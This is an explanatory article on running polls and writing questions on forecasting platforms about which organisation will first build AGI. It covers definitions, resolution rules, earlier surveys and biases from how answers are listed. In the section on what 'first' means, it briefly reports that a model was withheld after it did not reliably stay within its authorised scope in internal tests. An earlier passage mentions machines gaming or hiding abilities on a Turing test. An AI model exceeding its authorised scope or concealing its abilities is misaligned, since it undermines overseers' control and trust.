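# Forecasting who will first build AGI: running expert polls on forecasting platforms

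## The question of who will be first, and the platforms that ask it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches humans across most cognitive work. Several companies are competing to build one, though people disagree about the exact test it would have to pass. A forecast of who will first build AGI gives each candidate organisation a probability of getting there before all the others. Researchers have collected such forecasts in surveys of experts. Websites called forecasting platforms also collect them from many people, publish a combined figure and later score the forecasters. In Metaculus' live question *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025), for example, users divide 100% among a handful of developers. Alphabet, Google's parent company, led in the early months.

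### How "who" differs from "when"

Most forecasts about AGI give a range of years in which it might arrive. In June 2026, about 1,700 Metaculus users had a central estimate of 23 June 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI system, a lower bar than full AGI, with a range from November 2026 to March 2032. A forecast of a date can be nearly right. If the system arrives in January 2029, a forecaster who expected it in June 2028 is off by seven months. There is no similar way to measure how close a forecaster came if they gave OpenAI a 70% chance of being first and Anthropic got there instead.

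Only one organisation can be first to build AGI (ties and joint projects need their own rule), so a forecaster's probabilities must add up to 100%, and raising one company's probability means lowering the total for the rest. Some of the 100% should go to developers nobody has thought to list.

The first AGI can be built only once, so forecasts of who will build it can't be checked against earlier races. By contrast, a meteorologist forecasts rain every day, and after a year anyone can count how often it rained on the days given a 70% chance.

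The answer also depends on what counts as AGI. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a March 2009 survey of 21 participants at an AGI conference. It covered four milestones: passing the Turing test (conversing well enough to pass as human), solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, doing Nobel-quality science, and going beyond human level. The respondents agreed that the superhuman milestone would not come before the others, but they disagreed on the order of the other three. One thought Nobel-quality science was easier than the Turing test, because a machine that passes the test has to hide its superior abilities. If the milestones can fall in different orders, different organisations could reach them first, so two polls on who will build "AGI" may have different winners depending on which milestone each poll uses.

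The definition of AGI has a large effect on forecast dates. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The date also affects who is likely to be first. If AGI arrives in two years, its builder is almost certainly an organisation that already exists and has the staff and computers, but if it arrives in the next century, the builder may not have been founded yet.

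### Forecasts, calibration and resolution

A probability forecast is a number for how likely someone thinks an event is. For their *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) asked participants at a conference on machine intelligence in January 2011 how likely it was that Watson, an IBM computer, would beat the human champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* the following month. Participants gave probabilities from 30% to 90%, with a median of 64.5%, and Watson went on to win.

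That result doesn't show whether 64.5% was a good forecast. The person who said 90% came closer than the person who said 30%, but a single win is compatible with both figures. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so it can be measured only over many events. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 65% to each of a hundred events, about 65 of them happen. Survey designers sometimes add short-term questions to measure calibration. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) put four such questions to attendees of AI conferences in 2018. Two were about whether self-driving cars of a given level would be available by the end of 2019 and of 2021. Four questions are very few, but they can be resolved within a few years. Any evidence on calibration for the question of who builds AGI first has to come from other questions.

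A forecasting platform resolves a question by declaring its outcome under written rules called resolution criteria. For example, Metaculus users forecast what percentage of Italy's gas storage would be full on 15 May 2026 according to AGSI, a public source of storage data. Their central estimate was 54.7%, and the platform resolved the question by looking up the figure, 54.26%. There is no comparable public data for AGI. One way around this is to ask whether a lab has claimed to have built it. Metaculus' *Major AI lab claims to have created AGI in 2025* resolved as No, and settling it did not require anyone to decide what AGI is.

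A multiple-choice question has several exclusive answers whose probabilities must sum to 100%. Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2025) is a close and much easier relative of the AGI question. It concerns the top place on one public leaderboard, LMArena's Text Arena, on 13 November 2026. At one point the crowd's forecast looked like this:

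| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| Google | 41% |
| OpenAI | 20% |
| xAI | 14% |
| Anthropic | 13% |
| A Chinese organisation | 10% |
| Another organisation | 2% |

The question has a fixed date, a named source and a rule for ties. If two models tie, the one with the higher score counts as first, and if their scores are equal, the one with more votes does. Anyone writing a question about AGI has to find a substitute for each of these.

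Good Judgment Open and Metaculus are forecast aggregation sites, which combine the probabilities people submit and score forecasters for accuracy. On prediction markets, the other kind of platform, people instead trade contracts whose prices can be read as probabilities. If a contract pays one dollar when an event happens and nothing otherwise, a price of 15 cents implies a probability of about 15%. A trader who believes the true chance is 25% expects to gain ten cents per contract, so she buys, which pushes the price up.

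Kalshi and Polymarket, the two biggest prediction markets, use real money, and Manifold uses play money. According to The Information, traders on Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing in the following year that it had developed AGI, while two Manifold markets had Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, as the favourite to develop it first. These findings do not conflict, because a company can announce AGI without having built it, or be the first to announce it after another company has already built it.

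### A short history of the question

Polls on human-level AI go back at least to 1972, when Donald Michie asked participants in a lecture series in London how far off it was. Most said 50 years or more. Gruetzemacher and colleagues count eleven further surveys between 2006 and their own, and nearly all the results they report from these are about timing. At a 2006 conference, 41% of a group of academic AI researchers thought computers would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said never. An online survey the next year asked a single question, also about timing, and drew 888 responses.

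*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports the results of the 2009 conference survey. The researchers asked experts how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if the first AGI able to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the United States military, or a private company seeking profit. They did not ask who would be first, although people looking for early polls on that question sometimes start with this paper. Estimates varied widely. Four experts put the chance of a bad outcome above 60% whoever the developer was, and only four gave the same estimate for all three developers. Most of the group therefore thought the risk depended on who built AGI first, but they disagreed about which developer was the most dangerous.

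The sample was small, with 21 specialists, and far from neutral. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* cautions that people who attend a conference on building AGI are probably selected for optimism about its timing. It also reports trouble over the definition of "Turing test", even though the survey was conducted face to face. Some participants asked what the term meant, and the researchers told them to think of a one-hour version because chatbots might game a five-minute one.

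In January 2011, Sandberg and Bostrom ran what appears to be the first poll to address this question directly. They defined human-level machine intelligence as a system able to "substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including tasks that require scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. They told respondents to assume that such a system was possible, asked what type of organisation was most likely to develop it first, and requested a probability for each of six options: industry, academia, military or government, a small independent group or individual, an open-source project, and "other".

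Thirty-five people returned the survey, a response rate of about 41%. They gave the highest probabilities to industry, academia and the military, with no statistically significant difference among the three, and generally gave the other options less. A sample this small could miss a sizeable difference, so the lack of a significant one is weak evidence that respondents considered the three equally likely. Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking the results "with a large grain of salt", since the participants had selected themselves and some had come in groups that presumably shared views.

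Some of the smaller findings are more useful to someone designing a poll today. One participant remarked that military and government AI draws on industry and academia, and Sandberg and Bostrom added that a state would presumably take over a breakthrough quickly if it looked strategically important. In that case, two of the poll's answer options would describe the same project at different times. Under "other", respondents wrote in the finance industry, an accident in a narrow AI project, and "unattributable", which suggests that the world might not be able to tell who was first. People who gave open-source projects a higher chance also tended to expect an extremely good outcome (a correlation of 0.64), but the poll cannot show whether they hoped for what they predicted or had reasons for both predictions.

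Over the following decade, the field shifted towards companies. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2020) found 72 active AGI research projects. These were more concentrated in private corporations than the projects in its 2017 survey, with fewer academic projects and fewer military connections.

In November 2020 a large online forum where people discuss AI risk published a post with prediction widgets, bars in the text that readers could click to record a probability. Two of its questions came close to asking who would build AGI. The first asked whether there would be an arms race in the approach to AGI, defined as at least two companies, projects or countries competing at the cutting edge, each within two years of the other's technology. The 91 people who answered put the probability at about 76%. The second asked whether a single AGI or AGI project would gain enough of an advantage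 to dominate the world, and 86 people put that at about 62%.

The widgets also showed a weakness of asking separate yes/no questions about mutually exclusive outcomes. Three of them covered how many further breakthroughs AGI would need, and the post reminded readers that their three answers should not total more than 100%. The crowd's figures were 33.5%, 43.1% and 25.4%, which add up to 102%. Different people had answered each question, and the format did not keep the combined total within 100%.

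The same thing happened on a larger scale on Metaculus, which ran a set of yes/no questions about what kind of institution would develop the first AGI. The question about for-profit corporations, Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* (2021), opened on 5 November 2021 and later stood at 89%. The user MaxR asked the same about universities in *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI*, and 92 forecasters put the probability at 4%. Government projects and non-profit corporations stood at 10% each, so the four probabilities add up to 113%.

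Part of the excess may be legitimate, because the categories overlap. A company working inside a government programme could make two of the answers Yes, and many private universities are non-profit corporations. The rest may come from separate groups of forecasters who never had to reconcile their figures. Someone who needs a probability for each kind of organisation cannot tell how much of the 13 points comes from each cause. The low figure for universities still contrasts sharply with 2011, when academia shared the top group with industry, though the two sets of forecasters have little in common.

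The multiple-choice question that opened on Metaculus in August 2025 removed the arithmetic problem and listed organisations by name instead of by type. By June 2026 it also had an "Other" option. It stays open until the end of 2075. An early reading showed 61 forecasters, and by late July 2026 there were 98, far fewer than the about 1,700 who had forecast the date of weakly general AI.

### Who uses these forecasts

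Sarma and colleagues say that government officials who set national policy, investors who allocate capital and laboratory leaders who plan research have a stake in AGI forecasts, and that research funders also have to decide on them. Their report covers timing and excludes the relative capabilities of nations, so the uses of a forecast of "who" are partly inferred. An official could use one to decide which developers to supervise or negotiate with first, an investor to compare companies, and a funder to choose whose safety practices to study. Funders have certainly consulted forecasts of "when". *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, a review by GiveWell, which researches where donations do most good, cites surveys in which many AI researchers gave a substantial probability to machines that could carry out most human professions within 10 to 40 years. Sarma and colleagues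 also think that decision-makers underuse forecasts, in part because an official can't tell from a bare 20% whether a given policy would change it. They recommend conditional questions, in which forecasters estimate the probability under different policies. The 2009 survey used conditional questions too, with respondents estimating the likelihood of harm depending on who built AGI.

### The steps of the work

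The organiser of such a poll first defines "AGI", "first" and "organisation", then lists the possible answers and gives a reasoned probability for each. The next step is to choose a platform, since sites differ in how they collect forecasts and reward accuracy. The organiser may also run an expert panel, and must then decide whom to ask, how to phrase the questions and how often to repeat them. The organiser then combines the separate forecasts into one, checks whether forecasts of this kind are calibrated, and sets a procedure for deciding the outcome if the milestone turns out to be vague. Finally, both organisers and readers need to interpret the forecasts that exist today and judge how informative they are.

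## Writing a question that can be settled: what counts as AGI, as first and as an organisation

A question about who will build AGI first has to define "AGI", "first" and "organisation" in terms an outsider can check. According to Sarma and colleagues, different framings of the same definition can move estimated dates by 10 to 15 years, and a shift that large can also change which organisations are in contention.

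Question writers have used four kinds of test for AGI: a list of benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a score), a single composite score, performance in real jobs, and a developer's own announcement.

### Lists of benchmarks

The best-known lists of requirements come from two Metaculus questions about when "weakly general AI" and "general AI" will arrive. The weakly general question was once titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and its text from that time sets four requirements. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the general AI question, lists four harder ones.

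| | "Weakly general AI" | "General AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to unmask the machine |
| Language and knowledge | Score 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge | Average 90% on a large question-and-answer set, with at least 75% in every subject |
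| Mathematics or coding | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS coding benchmark at the first attempt |
| Action | Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions |

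One "unified" system has to meet all four requirements, so a developer can't bundle four specialised programs together. The system should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question, for example.

The Loebner Prize was a yearly chatbot contest that was last held in 2019, and no program ever won its silver medal. Metaculus resolved its question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* as Ambiguous. The weakly general question can still be settled without the contest because it requires only a test "of the type" that would have won the medal, but someone must judge which tests qualify.

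Ethan Mollick, a management professor who writes about AI, claimed in February 2026 that language models had already met three of the four requirements, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. The exact wording of the criteria leaves room for doubt about all three. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". The question requires a "robust" set of these, such as Winogrande, so a result on the original challenge may not be enough. For the SAT, Mollick's figure is 75%, but the requirement is a percentile among human students (a score of 600 in 2016). A bigger obstacle is the rule that the model's training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams. Outsiders can't confirm this, because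 developers train models on huge amounts of text and rarely list its contents.

That leaves *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game from 1984. At 60 frames per second, 100 hours of play is 21.6 million frames. In *TopoExplore* (2026), two programs that specialise in exploring such games reached the last of the 24 rooms in about 60% of runs. The successful runs took a median of 42 to 43 million frames, or nearly 200 hours if the count includes every frame of the game. Even a program that plays well may not satisfy the criterion, because a player can finish the first level after visiting 15 of the 24 rooms. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) presents a learning program with large gains on this game, but finishing levels doesn't prove that a program has explored every room.

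A general model would raise further problems. In September 2026 an enthusiast had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra play through *Portal*, a 3D puzzle game. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that the game stayed paused while the model thought, so about two hours of play took 24 hours. The model also received its character's position along with screenshots. If someone ran *Montezuma's Revenge* this way, the position data would break the rule that the system uses "just visual inputs", and forecasters could argue over whether thinking time counts towards the 100 hours. Some current model might pass a properly designed version of the test. If so, the date depends on when someone runs it, and a question about "who" with the same criteria would favour the first developer to make a serious attempt at an old video game.

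The general AI question also relies on ageing benchmarks. Its question-and-answer set, MMLU, covers 57 subjects, and a model must score 75% in every one. GPT-4o averaged 88.7% in 2024 and later models passed 90%, but a faulty answer key in one subject could still delay the question's resolution. On APPS, GPT-4 scored 22%, and by early 2025 most leading models had no published score, so a current model may be well above 90% without anyone having checked.

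Robotics may therefore decide the date. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, describes Anthropic's tests of whether its Claude models could make a four-legged robot carry out a set of tasks. In August 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 could not do them, and people working with the model needed 181 minutes for the whole set. In May 2026 Opus 4.7 completed all but one on its own in under ten minutes. Progress was fast, but controlling a walking robot is far short of fitting together the small parts of a model car.

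The robotics requirement may also determine which developer is first, since one that builds robots has an advantage over one that only sells software. But the criteria allow for a system "equipped with appropriate actuators", so a software company could use another firm's robot. A question about who builds AGI first would then need a rule for which of the two companies gets the credit.

A list like this can be too easy in some ways and too hard in others. A developer could fine-tune one language model (train it further on chosen examples) to do SAT problems, Winograd schemas and *Montezuma's Revenge*. Because a single set of weights (the numbers a model learns in training) would handle all three, the model would arguably be "unified" even if it wasn't good at much else. The seven traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put the chance that the general AI criteria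 are too weak at 76%. But a system that could do every office job in the world would fail if it couldn't handle a screwdriver.

### When a benchmark and the concept come apart

Newer benchmarks don't remove the problem. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles that a player has to work out without instructions. When the test came out in spring 2026, the foundation behind it said the test would show when true AGI arrives, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The best models then scored below 1%.

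On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the new model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, the software that passes the puzzles to a model and carries out its moves. This harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. ARC Prize treats the lower score as the fair comparison between developers, and it said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

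If a question had defined AGI as 85% on ARC-AGI-3 without naming a harness, its forecasters could now argue for either Yes or No. The organisation that made the test would not agree that AGI had arrived or that the benchmark had settled the matter. A question that uses any benchmark should therefore name the version, the harness, the tester and any limit on cost. It should also say what happens if the benchmark saturates (the top scores reach the ceiling), because leading benchmarks often do so within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues.

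### A composite score

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed an "AGI score" that adds up abilities across ten equally weighted categories. They define AGI as a system whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. The Manifold market *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* lists the categories: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, scored 58%. Developers have released several stronger models since, so GPT-5's score is a poor guide to the systems of late 2026.

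Under the market's rules, a system counts as AGI if it scores above 95%. Because the ten categories have equal weight, a system with full marks in nine and half marks in the tenth scores exactly 95% and does not qualify. The high threshold prevents a developer from making up for a serious weakness with strength elsewhere. If the threshold were 80%, a system could score zero on storing new memories and still pass with 90%.

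Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks instead of a fixed data set, so anyone can assess a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. This keeps the score from depending on outdated benchmarks, but two assessors may disagree, and near the threshold a difference of one or two points decides the outcome. The market accepts a score from Hendrycks and his co-authors or from a third party whose method is credibly comparable, and forecasters could dispute which methods qualify. The definition also deliberately excludes physical skill and economic value, so meeting it doesn't show whether a system could do a job.

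### Jobs and profits

Another Manifold market, *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, does define AGI by performance in jobs. A system qualifies if it matches or outperforms human professionals in at least 95% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024. The professionals used for comparison are those who earn up to the median salary for their job. The market's description includes what the system would have to do as a software developer, a remote scientist and a writer of educational material. As a developer, for example, it would have to ask clarifying questions, work in large existing codebases and adapt when the requirements change. A system fails if it keeps making critical errors that a competent professional would not.

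This kind of test is close to what most people mean by AGI, and it's hard to pass by memorising a test set. It is also very expensive to run, and nobody has a list of every remote job of 2024 with an exam for each. Whoever resolves the market will have to extrapolate from a few jobs, and its creator says that some judgement may be needed. Under the market's rules, widespread consensus among AI researchers takes precedence over the criteria. If researchers broadly agreed that AGI existed while the best system could do only 80% of the jobs, the market would resolve according to that consensus.

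Profit is easier to measure than ability. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to define AGI for their partnership as a system able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. But profits depend on prices, competition and running costs as well as ability. A very useful product could reach the figure without being general, and a general system would never reach it if running it cost more than customers would pay.

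Vaguer wording can leave traders unsure from the start what counts as AGI. The Manifold question *Will AGI come from a company whose primary product involves selling a* concerns companies that sell access to their models through an API (a connection through which other programs use a model) and defines AGI as a model that can solve any "Human-complete" task. One trader searched for the term, found a passing mention in a forum post and an old blog post, and asked what definition would exclude the models already on sale.

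### The developer's own claim

A question about whether a company has announced AGI is the easiest to resolve, but it measures the company's decision to make the announcement, which depends on publicity, contracts and lawyers as well as on the technology. Semafor reported that, by spring 2026, both the physicist who coined the term and Nvidia's chief executive had said AGI was already here. Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers train on, so its chief executive is hardly a neutral judge. If any prominent claim counted, AGI would already have been built, but it would be unclear who built it first.

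Both Metaculus date questions can also resolve on a "confident credible statement" by a system's developers, so a company could settle a question that appears to require a set of exams without its system sitting them in public. Relying on agreement among insiders isn't much safer. One trader in *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a market that required agreement by "industry experts", objected that such experts are biased.

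### What "first" means

Suppose Lab A finishes training a system in January, uses it privately from February and announces it in September. Lab B finishes a system of the same ability in April and announces it in May. An outside evaluator confirms Lab B's result in August and Lab A's in November. Lab A was first to train AGI and first to use it, while Lab B was first to announce it and first to have it verified.

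Gaps between building a model and releasing it are already common. In September 2026 Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from another unreleased model. There is no evidence that either model is AGI, but a developer that built AGI might have stronger reasons to withhold it, such as safety, secrecy or speeding up its own research. A rival that built AGI later but had fewer doubts about releasing it could then be the first to announce.

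Existing questions differ on what counts as being first. The two Metaculus questions use the date of the first public description of a system that later turns out to meet the criteria. *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* resolves to the organisation that achieves AGI and is first to reveal it, through a demonstration, a peer-reviewed paper or other verifiable evidence. The market on Hendrycks' score is stricter. Outside customers must be able to use the system, and the score must come out within six months of release, so a developer could run AGI privately for years and never count.

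The end of training is closest to the ordinary meaning of "build", but outsiders would have to rely on the developer's records, and a company that lost the race would have every reason to claim it had secretly built AGI months earlier. The date of verification is public but depends partly on how quickly an evaluator tests each system. Using the announcement date and requiring later confirmation avoids both problems, but it slightly changes the question. The title should make this clear to forecasters by using "announce" or "reveal" instead of "build".

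### What counts as an organisation

The API market shows how quickly a description of a company can become disputed. Its text lists OpenAI, Google Gemini and Anthropic as companies that sell models over an API, and X and Tesla among those that don't. Traders pointed out that Google's main product is search, that OpenAI's is arguably the ChatGPT website, and that X now had its own API. One asked whether revenue decides what a "primary product" is, and another whether the relevant date is the day AGI is announced. A list of named organisations avoids the dispute over primary products, but the question still needs to give a date on which each organisation's ownership counts.

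Mergers and joint projects need a rule about credit. *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* credits whichever partner clearly leads the core research. If Meta bought Anthropic and Anthropic's team led the work, Anthropic would get the credit, even if Meta provided the money and computers. If no partner clearly leads, the credit goes to the partner listed highest among the possible answers. OpenAI/Microsoft is at the top, so it gets the credit for any such collaboration involving either company, which gives it a small advantage unrelated to research.

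A rule based on research leadership credits the people who did the work, but outsiders may not know who led it. Ownership is easier to check, since a company's filings usually show who holds a majority of its voting shares. Under an ownership rule, Meta would win in the same example. Organisers should prefer the ownership rule if they want to know which company will control AGI, and the research leadership rule if they want to know which research team is best.

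Open weights also make it harder to decide who built a system, because anyone can download the model and train it further. Suppose a small company adds a week of training to a model that took another company a year, and the result passes the test. The small company made the winning system, but few people would say it built AGI by itself. The *Portal* run is a milder case, in which a hobbyist wrote the software that let Astra play, but OpenAI trained the model.

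Government involvement is even harder to classify. Sandberg and Bostrom expected a state to take over an important breakthrough quickly, which it could do by buying a developer, ordering it to work under official direction or becoming its main customer. The Manifold market counts government-led laboratories as governments but excludes government-funded work carried out mainly by a private company. This rule works well for research contracts, but it doesn't settle how to classify a company if officials take charge and the same staff continue the work.

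### If nobody succeeds in time

Voting on *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* closes at the end of 2029. If nobody has achieved human-level AGI by 2030, the market resolves to whoever "has made the most progress towards the criteria". The clause guarantees an outcome within a few years, which appeals to traders who don't want their stakes tied up for decades. It also means that the price combines two questions, who will achieve human-level AGI first and who will be closest if nobody has by 2030.

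Let *p* be the chance that someone reveals AGI in time, *a* a company's chance of being first if that happens, and *b* its chance of being judged the leader if it doesn't. The company's overall probability is then:

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

Suppose *p* is 20% and a company is priced at 24%. It might have a 40% chance of being first and a 20% chance of being judged the leader, since 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.24, with two-thirds of that probability coming from the fallback clause. The formula also gives 24% if the company has no chance of being first and a 30% chance of being judged the leader, or if it is certain to be first and has a 5% chance of being judged the leader. A reader can't tell from the price alone which of these is closest to the truth.

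"Most progress" is also vaguer than the criteria it replaces. The market has no agreed measure of partial progress, and the Astra result shows how much a score can depend on the harness. A company that kept its best system private would probably get less credit than one selling a slightly weaker system.

A separate answer for "no organisation by the deadline" solves most of this problem. If forecasters give that answer 80%, all the other answers, including Lab A, total 20%. If Lab A has 8%, its chance of being first if someone succeeds in time is 8 ÷ 20, or 40%. An organiser who also wants to know who will be ahead in 2030 can ask a second question with its own measure.

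### A model question

The text below follows from choosing computer-based jobs, an outside evaluator, the announcement date and an ownership rule. The deadline is an example, and the organiser would add the list of answers, which has to include "no organisation by the deadline".

*Which organisation will be the first to announce an AI system that passes the test below, by 31 December 2035?*

1. A system passes if an independent evaluator reports publicly that it matched or beat the median professional in at least 95 of 100 occupations. The evaluator draws the occupations at random from those that people can do entirely by computer, using the edition of the International Standard Classification of Occupations in force when the question opens. Working professionals grade the system's work alongside human work without knowing which is which.
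2. The evaluator chooses one harness, uses it with one version of the system for all 100 occupations, allows no human help, and publishes the harness and the cost. A developer may enter one system every six months.
3. An evaluator is independent if neither the developer nor its major investors own any part of it or can block its report. The developer may pay for the test.
4. The winner is the organisation whose passing system has the earliest public announcement. The evaluator must test the version that the developer announced. After the first passing report, the platform waits six months for reports on systems that other developers announced earlier. If two announcements fall on the same day in Coordinated Universal Time, the system that passed in more occupations wins. If the numbers are equal, the platform annuls the question.
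5. The developer is the organisation that directed the system's training. If another organisation holds more than half of its voting shares on the announcement date, the owner wins. Smaller investments and the supply of computers do not count. In a joint project without a majority owner, the partner that employed the most authors of the system's technical report wins.
6. If a developer started from weights that another organisation had published, whichever of the two used more computation in training counts as the developer. Writing software around a model does not count as training.
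7. A government wins if, on the announcement date, it owns more than half of the developer or has the legal power to direct its training. Grants, contracts and limits on release do not count.
8. A system announced by the deadline has 12 more months to pass. If none does, the answer is "no organisation by the deadline". If no evaluator offers the test when a developer announces AGI, a panel whose members the organiser named at the opening applies the same standard to the published evidence. If the panel cannot reach a majority, the platform annuls the question.

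Whether a system passes the test in clause 1 depends partly on which occupations are sampled. A system that can do exactly 95% of all eligible occupations would pass in at least 95 of a random 100 about 62% of the time. One that can do only 90% would pass about 6% of the time. If a developer could enter the weaker system ten times in quick succession, with a new sample each time, it would have about a 45% chance of passing at least once, so clause 2 limits entries. A larger sample would reduce the error but cost more, and testing 100 occupations with human graders is already a big project. Clause 8 includes a panel because it's quite possible that nobody will pay for the test.

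### Testing the text on edge cases

Before the question opens, the organiser can give the text to several people who had no part in writing it, along with a list of invented cases, and ask each of them to resolve every case alone. Wherever their answers differ, a clause needs rewriting. The list could start with these:

| Case | Outcome under the model text |
|---|---|
| A company finishes its system in March and announces it in October. A rival announces in August. Both systems pass. | The rival wins (clause 4). |
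| A company announces AGI but refuses outside testing, although an evaluator offers the test. | The announcement does not count (clause 1). |
| A system passes with its developer's harness and fails with the evaluator's. | It does not pass (clause 2). |
| One listed company buys another, whose staff go on to build the winning system. | The buyer wins (clause 5). |
| A hobbyist gives a published model a little extra training, and it passes. | The organisation that published the model wins (clause 6). |
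| A government takes control of a laboratory after training ends but before the announcement. | The government wins (clause 7). |
| Researchers widely agree that AGI exists after a company announces it, but no evaluator offers the test. | The panel decides (clause 8). |
| A company announces a system in November 2035, and it passes in June 2036. | The company wins if no earlier system passes (clause 8). |
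| A system can do all the sampled office work but can't control a robot. | It passes (clause 1). |

People can agree on what the text implies and still dislike the outcome. In the government case, officials win even though they trained nothing. That suits an organiser who wants to know who will control the first AGI. An organiser who wants to know who was able to build it should change the date in clause 7 to the end of training, though outsiders may find that date hard to check.

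## Listing the possible answers and working out a probability for each

The organiser of a poll on who will build AGI first has to list the possible answers before forecasters can give probabilities, and the list affects their forecasts. Forecasters tend to give an organisation a higher probability when it is listed separately than when it is part of a group, even if they have the same information in both cases.

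### Why the list changes the forecast

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler argued in *Support Theory* (1994) that people judge descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. An event usually seems more likely when its parts are listed. This is called the unpacking effect. In one experiment, participants put the chance that a death in the United States was due to natural causes at 58%. Other participants gave 18% to cancer, 22% to heart attack and 33% to "other natural causes", a total of 73% for the same set of deaths.

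One objection is that people take a question about cancer as a hint that cancer is likely. To test this, Tversky and Koehler asked each participant to estimate the share of couples whose number of children matches the last digit of the participant's phone number. A random digit can't be a hint, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

Experts show the effect too. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. A random half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had three more diagnoses on their list, including appendicitis. Both groups knew that the patient had only one condition and that the probabilities had to total 100%. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50%, while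 those with the long list gave a total of 69% to the three added diagnoses and "none of the above", which together cover the same possibilities. The probability for gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

Some of the doctors may have forgotten about appendicitis until they saw it on the list. But people also seem to start from equal shares. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Craig Fox and Robert Clemen argued that someone given four answers starts near 25% for each, someone given ten starts near 10%, and both then adjust too little for what they know. This produces partition dependence, which means that people's probabilities shift with how the possible answers are grouped or split. Fox and Clemen found this bias in five studies. It was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis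 still showed it.

The two explanations have different implications for an AGI poll. If forecasters forget serious candidates, a longer list makes their forecasts better. If they start by giving every listed candidate an equal probability, adding ten small start-ups takes probability away from the favourites for no good reason.

Trading doesn't remove the bias. *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* (Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues, 2013) reports experiments in which groups traded on the same events with different lists of outcomes. The Journalist's Resource gives the design and main figures in a summary with the same title. In the laboratory, 192 people traded on financial, sports and weather outcomes. The researchers divided each range of outcomes into four intervals, then merged the two lowest for one group and the two highest for another. For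 the temperature in Münster, the average price was 0.354 for "20 to 23.9°C" and 0.496 for "24°C or more", a total of 0.85. The group with a single contract for "20°C or more" priced it at 0.707. The average gap was 15 points for weather, 23 for sports and 27 for finance.

The researchers found a similar pattern outside the laboratory, in a several-week game where 456 players traded on basketball and football results. Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets* describes one case in which some players traded separately on the Miami Heat winning 4 to 7 and 8 to 11 playoff games, while others traded on 4 to 11. The prices of the two separate contracts again added up to more than the price of the single one. The researchers also saw signs of the bias in 153 markets on economic statistics run by Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs, and in betting on horse races. The evidence from the economic markets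 and horse races is weaker because traders were not randomly assigned to different lists.

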